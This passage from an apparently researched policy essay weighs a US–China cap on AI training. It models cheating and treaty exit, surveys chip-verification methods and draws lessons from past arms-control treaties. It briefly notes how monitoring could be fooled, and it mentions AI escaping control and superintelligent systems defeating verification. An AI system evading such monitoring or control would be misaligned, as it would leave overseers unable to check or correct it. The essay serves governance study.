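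A higher limit would also make inspection easier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as violations require less computation, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Better algorithms would keep reducing the computation required, so negotiators who began with a high limit would probably have to lower it later.

### Robots that learn on the job

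A cap on large training runs might also leave open the route to AGI that many Chinese scientists expect to work, in which AI learns by acting in the physical world. Qian reports that Chinese local governments have paid for camps where hundreds of robots practise real tasks and generate training data. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, has published a model that it calls a universal brain for physical AI and a step towards AGI. Researchers at Tsinghua University have proposed robots that keep updating their own models based on the results of their actions.

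Such a robot might learn through thousands of small updates, none of them near any threshold. The draft encourages robotics "for specific tasks", but a universal brain for robots is meant for every task. Someone would have to decide whether each project counted as task-specific, and the applications-focused state would resist any decision that restricted its factories.

The two sides' different theories of AGI could make a deal easier to reach. If Washington shares the American laboratories' expectation that AI will improve itself inside data centres, it can leave robots out of the deal and believe it has given up little. Chinese scientists who expect AGI to need a body could accept limits on giant language models and believe they have kept the route that matters. Neither side would have to persuade the other about how AGI will be built.

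But they can't both be right, and if the Chinese scientists are, a mutual cap would stop American companies on their strongest path and leave China free on its own. Many Chinese companies are also working hard on coding agents, so they have not given up the software route. Washington would have good reason to ask for at least a register of the largest robot-training projects. Beijing would lose some secrecy, but the work could continue.

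### How cheap is too cheap

A limit on something Chinese companies had no plans to do changes nothing for now. It matters only if Beijing changes its mind and still complies. The best terms would forbid something Chinese companies would otherwise do for ordinary commercial reasons, such as training ever larger models, while doing little harm to the rest of the economy.

In the earlier example of one-sided restraint, the convinced state valued a complete stop by its rival at 20, and the doubtful state expected to lose 2 by stopping. A term that removes only a fraction b of the doubtful state's chance of winning is worth 20b to the convinced state. The doubtful state loses 2b, plus an amount c in business, secrecy and independence. The two can make a deal if c is less than 18b. The values of b and c in the table are guesses, chosen to show how the terms compare.

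| Terms the doubtful state accepts | Share of its chance removed (b) | Other costs to it (c) | Worth to the convinced state | Least the doubtful state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 5% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Cap of 10²⁶, register from 1,000 chips | 40% | 1 | 8 | 1.8 |
| The same, with human approval of automated research | 70% | 3 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Cap of 10²⁴, register from 16 chips | 60% | 8 | 12 | 9.2 |
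| Whole draft, including limits on chip research | 95% | 20 | 19 | 21.9 |

Tests alone would have almost no cost or effect. The whole draft fails because it has a cost of 20, and even a complete stop would justify a cost of only 18. On these numbers, the high cap with a matching register and human approval of automated research creates the largest gain to share, 9.6. It would still be worth agreeing on if it removed only a fifth of the doubtful state's chance. The package could also include a ban on releasing the weights of models that failed dangerous-capability tests, at little extra cost.

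The result depends most on the rule for automated research. If inspectors could not tell whether people had reviewed the research before approving it, the package would be little better than the cap and register alone. An effective rule would make up for some of the cap's weakness, because AI systems could not discover better algorithms faster than people could examine them. Negotiators who wanted to protect industry would therefore do better to focus on that rule than on lowering the training cap to 10²⁴.

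Under the same package, American companies would reach the cap first and might lose more from limits on automated research, so the terms that burden China least would be among the hardest for Washington to accept. To sign, Washington would have to fear the technology enough to stop its own companies. It could also propose a cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ to spread the restrictions more evenly. A cap of 10²⁵ would have caught Pangu Ultra and GLM-4-Plus but not DeepSeek-V3.

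## Cheating and verification when one side discounts AGI

A government could agree to a cap on training runs and a rule on automated research, receive concessions in return, and secretly continue the restricted work. Its temptation to cheat depends on what it expects AGI to bring, which outsiders cannot observe.

### How doubt affects the temptation to cheat

In the earlier example of two convinced states that had agreed to halt, either would cheat if it had more than one chance in ten of succeeding. Doubt alone would not change that threshold, because the gain from winning in secret (90p) and the loss if the rival found out and an open race began (10p) are both proportional to p, the state's estimate of the chance of a decisive prize. If cheating had no other drawbacks, a state that thought AGI almost certainly unimportant would therefore cheat at the same odds as a convinced one.

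But cheating has costs that don't depend on AGI. Suppose that hiding a project costs 3, and that a state caught cheating also forfeits chips or tariff cuts worth 10. If s is the chance of success, cheating pays when

s × 90p − (1 − s) × (10p + 10) − 3 > 0.

| State's estimate of the chance of a decisive prize (p) | Chance of success above which cheating pays | Share of attempts inspectors must catch |
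|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 44% | 56% |
| 50% | 30% | 70% |

A state that doubts AGI would cheat only if it were almost sure of getting away with it, so even poor inspectors would deter it. But if its estimate of the chance of AGI rose from 5% to 25%, inspectors would have to catch more than five times as many attempts. The state would have no reason to announce the change, and its factories, chips and diplomats would look the same as before. So inspections that had been adequate for years could become inadequate without anyone noticing.

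The threat of losing concessions deters cheating only while some concessions can still be withheld or withdrawn. If the chips and tariff cuts had all arrived in advance and nobody could take them back, cheating would need a 70% chance of success to be worthwhile for the state that doubts AGI, but only a 16% chance for the state that expects it.

Doubt about AGI also creates a risk of violations that the government doesn't intend. A government that thinks the forbidden work is pointless won't put its best people on looking for it, so a company that believes in AGI might break the rules without the government knowing. The penalty gives the government a reason to look, but also a reason to cover up what it finds. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to cover up by waiving the penalty for violations that a government reports itself.

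### Why inspection looks disproportionate to a doubter

Under the earlier breakout numbers, a convinced state would lose 55 if a rival secretly succeeded, and a doubtful one would lose 5.5. If inspections cut the chance of such a success from 40% to 10%, they would be worth 16.5 to the convinced state and 1.65 to the doubtful one. If each state also loses 5 by exposing business and military secrets to foreigners, the doubtful state ends up 3.35 worse off, even though the inspectors treat both countries alike.

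The convinced state also worries about leaks through the inspectors, because it thinks its secrets could decide the race. If leaks raised its rival's chance of winning by five percentage points, it would lose another 0.5 × 0.05 × 200 = 5. It would still be 6.5 better off with inspections, so it could compensate its rival for accepting them.

In a one-sided deal, the state that doubts AGI could find it harder to let in inspectors than to stop the work. It wanted 2 for stopping, and would now want 7. Its officials might also suspect that the foreign inspectors were really looking for something else, since the officials themselves do not believe that anything in their data centres could decide the future of the world.

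Under a mutual halt, the state that expects AGI would be more tempted to cheat, and the state that doubts AGI would care less about catching it. The doubtful state still has a selfish reason to monitor its rival, because it might be wrong about AGI. If it changed its mind in the fourth year of an agreement, it would want to know what its rival had done in the first three, and it would need records kept from the start.

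### Counting and locating chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how the United States and China might check on each other. They assume that a cheating government would spend billions of dollars on forbidden work and perhaps billions more on hiding it. That assumption fits a government that expects AGI better than it fits a company evading an inattentive ministry. Simpler checks might catch such a company.

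They would start with a register of AI chips like the one in the draft treaty. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres and check the serial numbers of a random sample. Cameras and guards at the exits would show whether anyone moved chips between visits, much as American and Soviet inspectors once watched the gates of each other's missile plants.

All this needs permission more than new technology. It is easiest for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. It is harder for the millions of chips already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. Even by Epoch AI's low estimate, the chips smuggled into China are equivalent to 290,000 H100s, which could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days if linked together.

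A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another computer answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from a government that possessed the chips.

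Tracking chips seems more practical than looking for secret data centres. Satellites can spot large buildings and new power lines, but they can't easily tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and a cheat could spread its training across many small sites. Searching for buildings might work if the forbidden projects needed more than 50,000 chips. Even then, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), finding a data centre doesn't establish what its owner uses it for.

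### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could read the code running on the chips. This would need little new technology, but it would expose information that a government might guard as closely as the positions of its nuclear weapons. Most alternatives are designed to reveal less.

One option is to divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else, so that a group can answer questions in text but can't join a large training run. Inspectors can check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing any code. The limits would also hamper work with images and video, which would hurt a country that wants AI to watch production lines and guide robots more than a country that mainly sells chatbots.

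Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips draw. This measurement alone is easy to fool, because a cheat could disguise its training as other work by slowing it by about a fifth. So an inspector would first read the code while the chips did an approved job and record the pattern of power use, then later check only that the pattern hadn't changed.

For a declared training run, the owner would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training in a data centre that both countries trusted, and report only whether the results matched. Building such a data centre may be the hardest part.

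A more ambitious device is a sealed box that holds the AI chip and a second, simpler processor. The second processor could log the chip's work, limit which other chips it can connect to, or shut the chip down unless an international body renewed its licence. Opening the box would destroy the chip. Each government would need to be sure that the other had not built a secret way in.

| Method | What the inspected state gives up | Estimated time to readiness (2024) |
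|---|---|---|
| Register and hand count | Access to its data centres | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Some work with images and video | Under 1 year |
| Power readings matched to approved code | Temporary access to its code | Under 2 years |
| Timed replies from chips | Little, if it trusts the chips | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared training | Its records, inside a trusted site | 1–5 years |
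| Sealed boxes that monitor chip use | Control over part of each machine | 2–5 years |

These are rough estimates by Scher and Thiergart, who think more access can often make up for missing technology. A state that doubts AGI would rather rely on technology, because it minds giving up access. If a deal is easiest while that doubt lasts, negotiators will have to rely on the methods the state likes least, apart from the slow links.

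Whatever method they use, inspectors must add up the chip time they have accounted for and show that too little remains for a forbidden run. A country with 100,000 H100s has about 36.5 million chip-days in a year. If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take about 1.2 million of them, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the total. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9%. Even honest operators would struggle to meet that standard, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might really use 50% more, and a cheat could hide other work in the difference.

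### Intelligence and informants

Governments would also look for undeclared activity using spies, satellites, hacking and records of electricity use, none of which require the other side's consent. Both would keep using these methods after signing an agreement, so a state that doubts AGI could reasonably ask why it should accept inspectors as well. Inspections would still be useful because intelligence is much better at raising suspicions than at settling them. Scher and colleagues would let a suspicious party follow up a tip by demanding an inspection at short notice.

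Only hundreds or thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design and make its chips, so a government could notice if many of them dropped out of sight. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, because employees can describe research projects that sensors would miss. But an employee is likely to report forbidden work only if she knows it is forbidden, thinks it matters, and trusts somebody to protect her. In a country whose officials regard AGI as an American obsession, she might not think the work is worth reporting.

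### Why automated research is harder to check

The methods above are designed to detect thousands of chips working together for weeks, but automated AI research consists largely of running separate copies of an existing model. The slow links that prevent large-scale training would not stop this research, because they are meant to allow this kind of work with text.

A model that fixes a bank's software uses electricity in much the same way as one that improves the training of its successor, so an inspector would have to read what the copies were writing. Even the text might not show which kind of work a model was doing, since a better way to schedule work on chips helps both the bank and the laboratory. The result may also be a page of ideas, which a researcher can memorize and take out of the building.

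To monitor all use of a model, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping its weights in a secure data centre and watching that data centre closely. This cannot work for models whose weights Chinese companies have already published. It might work for the strongest American models, whose weights the companies keep private, so the burden would fall unevenly.

Under the rule considered earlier, a person must approve new training methods and large experiments. Inspectors could compare the approvals with the experiments that actually ran and question the people who signed them. Large experiments would show up in the chip records, but an unapproved method that needed only a few chips to test would not.

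In 2026, Scher listed 28 possible ways of checking limits on AI research, covering secret projects, declared high-risk organisations, declared chips and the spread of the technology. The draft treaty relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to check these limits. Eventually, an AI system that both governments trusted might read a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken the rules, or developers might train models to refuse forbidden research. Scher and Thiergart think such training is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years' work, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. They also doubt that any of their methods would withstand a superintelligent system trying to defeat them.

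### The weapons that both sides thought useless

On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, after a six-month review found that they offered no compelling military advantage. The United States destroyed its stocks with reporters watching. In April 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and others in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The treaty came into force in 1975 and had no inspectors.

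The Soviet military had also come to doubt these weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, relies largely on interviews with scientists who worked on the programme, since the official papers remain secret. By the late 1960s many generals thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. According to one of the scientists, the military command considered closing the programme.

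Then genetic engineering changed the calculation. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw how far Soviet biology had fallen behind and decided that the military would pay to help it catch up. Colleagues credited him with saying that medicines won no money from the Central Committee, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". He reportedly wrote to the Committee in 1970 or early 1971, proposing an effort like the one that had built the Soviet atomic bomb. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, argued for the idea within the military. Sometime between 1969 and 1971 the leadership decided on a huge new programme to create germs more dangerous than those found in nature.

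So Moscow was already breaking the Convention when it signed. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons besides five military facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an apparently civilian drug organisation. Western governments didn't learn the full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised American and British inspectors access to the sites, but the military laboratories stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia resumed its denials.

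Soviet officials couldn't check on the Americans either. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing in secret. American intelligence had made this easier to believe with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a hidden programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

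In this case the United States was the doubtful party. A government that thinks a weapon is nearly useless expects to lose little if its rival keeps some, so it has little reason to insist on inspections, and doubts about the weapons' value probably helped the treaty to pass. But the American judgement concerned the weapons of 1969. New science changed what such weapons might do, and the Soviet generals changed their minds about them while their diplomats were still negotiating. A country that discounts AGI because today's methods seem inadequate would run the same risk if somebody else found better ones.

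The comparison has limits. American doubt about germ weapons may have been partly feigned, because secret trials had shown that they could kill on a vast scale. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons weren't worth having. Inspectors might not have stopped the Soviet programme, since a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the Soviet decision, along with rivalry with the United States and China and the ambitions of scientists.

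The cheating also did Moscow little visible good, because a secret weapon does not deter anyone. The deception did the Americans little harm, as people who discounted the weapons would have predicted. A state that believed in AGI could not count on a rival's secret AGI project being as harmless. However, frontier training, unlike growing bacteria, needs thousands of chips from a handful of factories. Automated research is closer to the biological case, because small teams could do it under cover of ordinary software work.

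### Thin checks now or strong checks early

The case for starting with light checks is that a state that doubts AGI has little reason to cheat. With the earlier numbers, catching one attempt in ten is enough to deter it, and a register with occasional visits might catch that many. Demanding stricter checks could lose the deal, or require concessions that would be better used to get a tighter limit.

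But this argument applies only to the state that doubts AGI. The convinced state is tempted to cheat from the first day, and if it wants a mutual halt to last, it has to be ready to prove that it is complying. A doubtful partner that insisted on checks in American laboratories would be protecting itself in case its doubts were wrong.

Verification tools would also take time to build. Replacing most of the world's AI chips with more secure ones would take over a year once the factories were ready, and designing the new chips would take years before that. Scher and Thiergart therefore want work to begin early on sealed boxes, trusted data centres, chips that can run models but not train them, and the tracking of existing chips. If inspectors started building these tools only when a doubtful state became convinced, in the third year, they would have nothing adequate until perhaps the fifth year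 or later. They would also be asking for more access just as the other side acquired something to hide.

Delay does the most harm to efforts to count chips. Missing chips are hard to find because, from a distance, they look like any other computer part. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and the number of chipmakers will grow. By contrast, inspectors could start reading code later and lose only the record of earlier work.

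A sensible compromise would therefore register chips thoroughly from the start and add the more intrusive checks later, on dates fixed in the agreement, because a state that had quietly changed its mind about AGI would never volunteer for closer inspection. The state that doubted AGI would still see the later checks as a burden, so the state that expected AGI would have to offer more when the agreement was signed. It could withhold part of what it offered until each new check was working, which would also leave the other state with something to lose.

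## What happens to arms limits when a party comes to want the weapon

Inspectors can catch a state that cheats, but they can't stop one from openly withdrawing, which most treaties allow. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, quoted in Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005), describes exit clauses as a lawful, public way for a state to end its obligations, often just by giving notice. If a state that doubted AGI was coming came to expect it, it could withdraw lawfully and be training frontier models a few months later. Governments have previously limited weapons that they then came to want, so there is some evidence of how long such limits last.

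### Bombs from balloons, 1899–1907

At the peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by similar means". The delegates had little to lose by agreeing, because balloons went where the wind took them. When Austria tried to bomb Venice with small balloons in 1849, the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. Hardly anyone tried again before the conference, according to *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a legal history that draws on the conference records.

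Airships with engines were more promising. French engineers had flown one in 1884, and Count Zeppelin had started building his first. Russia had ordered an airship from a French firm and then refused to accept it, and another, built in St Petersburg, met with disaster before it could fly. Royse infers that Russia wanted to forbid a weapon it seemed unable to build. If so, Russia was a trailing state seeking a mutual halt, and we should give little weight to its professed humanitarian motive.

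A sub-committee approved the permanent ban. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, then objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever", and proposed five years instead. The US government was then paying $50,000 towards a flying machine. The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years but gave way so that the vote would be unanimous. Holls (1900) insists in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* that the delegates acted only out of humanity, but he also writes that the short term preserved their "liberty of action" if inventors made progress.

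The delegates were therefore unsure rather than dismissive, and they protected themselves with an early end date, as a cautious, doubtful state would. Nobody broke the ban while it lasted. Russia and Japan were both parties when they went to war in 1904, but they had only balloons without engines, which they would probably have lost if they had sent them over enemy lines.

The ban expired in September 1905. By the time a second conference met in 1907, France and Germany had military airships, and France had tried dropping bombs from them. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Thirty states voted for it and nine abstained, according to *The Peace Convention*, a press report of the time in Papers Past. France and Russia were among the five that voted against, and Germany said it would agree only if everyone did. Russia had proposed a permanent ban in 1899, but now wanted to forbid only the bombing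 of undefended towns.

The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. But Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, while France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Since the ban applied only to wars among its parties, it restrained none of the great powers in practice. An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed London from 1915.

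Royse concluded that no state in modern times had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The balloon vote supports his claim well. But if every weapon that states agree to limit counts as one they did not really need, no treaty could disprove it.

### Battleships, 1922–1936

All the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 considered battleships valuable. The treaty limited Japan's navy to 60% of American or British strength, gave France and Italy smaller shares, and barred any new battleship above 35,000 tons. Many Japanese officers had wanted 70%. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose a building race, and in return the Americans and British promised not to add to most of their fortifications in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's telegrams, so even before Katō conceded,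 the American negotiators knew Japan would accept 60%.

The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone, then or later, by giving two years' notice, without having to give a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Officers who had always resented the ratio had gained power, especially after the army seized Manchuria in 1931, and they thought Japan would do better without a limit, though its view of battleships had not changed. Finke notes that several parties had by then broken the treaty in spirit or outright.

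The treaty's two-year notice period gave the other parties time to prepare, but Japan used it too. Its designers were already working on the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the permitted size, and construction began in November 1937. The United States had started building a new battleship the month before.

The Washington Naval Treaty is the best historical evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument that two governments which both wanted a decisive weapon could not keep a limit on it. Its parties wanted battleships, yet largely kept to their limits for almost 15 years. However, battleships took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch, so no party could break out quickly. The navies also turned to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Gerard Smith later feared that SALT would cause the same kind of diversion.

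In his introduction to Royse's book, the American naval officer J. O. Fisher pointed out that if every country scrapped its warships, the one with the most merchant ships would command the sea, because it could arm them. A cap on training would likewise favour whichever country had the most chips running existing models, since it could switch them to training when the cap ended.

### Missile defences, 1972–2002

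The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the closest case to a deal between states that doubted the weapon they were limiting. Washington and Moscow both doubted that interceptors could stop a large attack, since extra warheads could overwhelm them cheaply. They also feared that building defenses would drive the other side to build more missiles. Each agreed to defend no more than two sites, and the limit was later reduced to one. The United States shut its only site in 1976 because it had decided the site was not worth running.

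The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either party could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its "supreme interests". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1998 North Korea launched a long-range missile over Japan. Many Americans now wanted interceptors to stop a handful of missiles from a small country, a purpose the negotiators had barely considered. When George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, he said that the treaty hindered defence against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

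Russia called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but did not treat it as an emergency, since its arsenal could have overwhelmed any defence the Americans might build. The treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

Shared doubt about missile defense therefore supported the ABM Treaty's limits for about 30 years, much longer than the balloon ban lasted. Years of public argument in Washington had also warned Moscow that the United States might withdraw. The treaty required only six months' notice, but this mattered little because the technology developed slowly, and the first new American interceptors were not in place until 2004. An AI agreement could not count on such slow development, and a party might leave it for the same reason Bush left the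 ABM Treaty, concern about a third country that had never signed.

### Why South Korea has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Korea has kept to a limit on nuclear weapons despite having good reasons to want them. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, while its government was secretly trying to acquire the means to make a bomb. Washington threatened to withdraw support, and South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The bomb became more attractive after North Korea tested one in 2006, and polls have often found that most South Koreans want their country to have one. Yet South Korea has stayed in the treaty, and according to Finke, North Korea is the only state that has ever given notice of leaving.

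South Korea would lose something every year if it left the treaty. Its nuclear power stations need imported fuel, and it depends on trade and on American protection. It also has no plants for making bomb material, so it would be exposed to sanctions, and perhaps attack, before it had a bomb. When South Korean interest in a bomb rose again in 2023, Washington gave Seoul a larger say in planning for nuclear war, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. In the model's terms, South Korea is a seller that wanted more in return for its restraint, and the United States is the buyer that provided it.

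The example is encouraging for the design of a deal but less so for China, which does not depend on a foreign army. North Korea, which had less to lose, shows how little a notice period can be worth. In 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice with one day left. In 2003 it claimed that it had to wait only that remaining day. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, though many governments do not recognise its withdrawal.

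### Finke's proposal

Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight sets of agreements, treating the ozone treaties as one.

| Agreement | Term | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | 2 years, no reason needed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months |
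| Ozone treaties (1985, 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years |
| START I (1991) | 15 years, then extensions of 5 | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, but not during a war |

Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three. All the nuclear and biological agreements require a state that leaves to cite extraordinary events. None of the eight agreements sets out conditions for ending it once it has served its purpose. Finke thinks an AI agreement needs such conditions, because most people who want to limit AI also want its benefits eventually.

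He recommends a five-year term, with restrictions from the start. During that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. His model is the ozone agreement of 1985, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later. If the parties had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

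This arrangement is vulnerable to a change in beliefs, because a newly convinced state that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke's agreement, like the ban of 1899, would end unless the parties agreed to extend it, whereas the naval treaty would have continued unless somebody acted to end it. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a limit to expire would spend its last months preparing.

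Finke would also let a party leave early with four months' notice. He chose that period to give members time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that had already bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and begun building a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 international agreements, and Finke calculates that four months falls at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so most require longer.

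Finke's reasoning applies to an outsider that has to build its computing capacity, but a member that changes its mind may already have everything it needs. With 100,000 linked H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about 12 days after its notice expired. Finke says he would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier.

Omitting a withdrawal clause would not quite lock the parties in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave any treaty if all the other parties consent, and in rare cases if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way that nobody foresaw. A government that changed its mind about AGI would struggle to use the second route, since negotiators who had argued about AGI for months could hardly call it unforeseen. It might break the agreement instead, which is why Finke wants to preserve a lawful way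 out.

### What easy exit costs the other side

States can make a treaty as hard to leave as they like. Huikuri (2023) notes that members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why negotiators might want something in between. A right to leave is insurance, so more states will sign, and a long notice period protects the others from a sudden departure.

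In a one-sided deal on AI, a state convinced that AGI offers a decisive prize would get a doubtful rival to stop work, as insurance against the rival changing its mind. Suppose evidence emerges during the agreement that settles whether the prize is real, early enough for the rival to resume work. If the rival could leave at once and carry on as though it had never stopped, it would give up nothing by joining. The deal would then be worthless to the convinced state, because it would restrain the rival only while restraint made no difference.

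Let f be the fraction of its chance of winning that the doubtful state loses before it can resume. With the earlier numbers, that state's expected loss from the deal is 0.05 × f × 0.2 × 200 = 2f, and the convinced state's expected gain is 0.5 × f × 0.2 × 200 = 20f. The values of f below are guesses.

| Exit terms | f | Least the doubtful state would accept | Most the convinced state would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
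| Leave at once, with nothing lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months' notice, chips still in place | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 years' notice, large clusters taken apart | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| No exit | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Making an agreement harder to leave raises its value to the buyer ten times as fast as it raises the compensation the seller needs, so the two states have a larger gain to share. A government that is confident in its doubts about AGI should accept little in return for giving up its right to leave, because it doesn't expect to use that right. One that insists on a quick exit may be less doubtful than it claims, although it may only distrust the other side.

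However, a long notice period is useful only if inspectors stay until it ends. A state that had become convinced about AGI and had to wait two years would be tempted to start work in secret, as Japan's designers did on paper.

### What could hold after beliefs change

South Korea's example suggests making payments that stop when a party leaves. Suppose the doubtful state comes to share its rival's estimate of p = 0.5, and would recover half its original chance of winning by leaving. Leaving is then worth 10 to it, so it stays only if it would forfeit more than that. With equal instalments of 2.2 a year for five years, only 4.4 would be left to forfeit after the third year, which is too little to keep it in. The payments would have to be larger towards the end, when the temptation to leave is probably strongest. A seller who remembered Ukraine would distrust such a schedule, so the buyer might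 have to deposit the later payments with a third country.

A state that leaves a treaty also damages its reputation. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist who examined treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for complying with an AI agreement if the parties can't switch off each other's chips. But a government that expected AGI to be decisive would care much less about future trade deals than a government leaving a tax treaty would.

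Physical obstacles remain even if a government's beliefs change. Slow connections between groups of chips would help inspectors, and they would also delay a state that wanted to leave, because it would have to rewire its data centres before a large training run. Negotiators could also borrow from the Energy Charter Treaty and require that chips sold under the deal stay under inspection for some years after either party left. A state could refuse the inspectors, but that would reveal its intentions.

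Domestic law has sometimes kept a state in a treaty, but it might slow an American withdrawal only a little and a Chinese one hardly at all. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, the country's High Court annulled the notice of withdrawal and South Africa remained bound, as Helfer recounts. In the United States, Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority, and an appeals court upheld his power to do so, according to *Treaty Exit in the United States*. The Supreme Court then had the case dismissed without deciding whether he had that power. Galbraith (2018) argued that leaving important agreements was legally easy for presidents but politically difficult, yet Trump has since taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice. In China, the legislature's standing committee decides whether to abandon treaties, but it would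 not obstruct a decision by the Party's leaders.

Shared fear would remove the wish to leave a mutual halt, but that fear can fade. One reason for limiting missile defences had been the worry that they would provoke Moscow into building more missiles, and by 2001 Americans worried about this less. A quiet decade under an AI agreement might similarly persuade people that the danger had been exaggerated.

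### Whether a short agreement would be worth having

A limit that lasted only two years might still take away a fifth of the doubtful state's chance. By the same formulas, the convinced state would gain 4 and the doubtful state would lose 0.4. If the doubtful state also lost 5 by showing its data centres to foreigners, as in the earlier example, it would want 5.4 in return, more than the convinced state would gain, so there would be no deal. Under a longer agreement that removed half the doubtful state's chance, the convinced state would gain 10 and the doubtful state would lose 6, if most of the harm from inspections came at the beginning. So a short one-sided deal makes sense only with light inspections.

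Two frightened states could use a short mutual halt for a different purpose, to test verification methods before relying on them for longer. Some of the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe could be ready within two years. The halt would also have to end safely. If the computing power available for a single training run kept doubling every six months, developers could train with 16 times as much after a two-year halt as they could at its start, and with about 1,000 times as much after five years. Raising the limit in steps, as Finke suggests, would avoid such a jump, but a government in a hurry would have to agree to it. The parties would do best to write the steps into the original agreement, before either knew which of them would be in a hurry.
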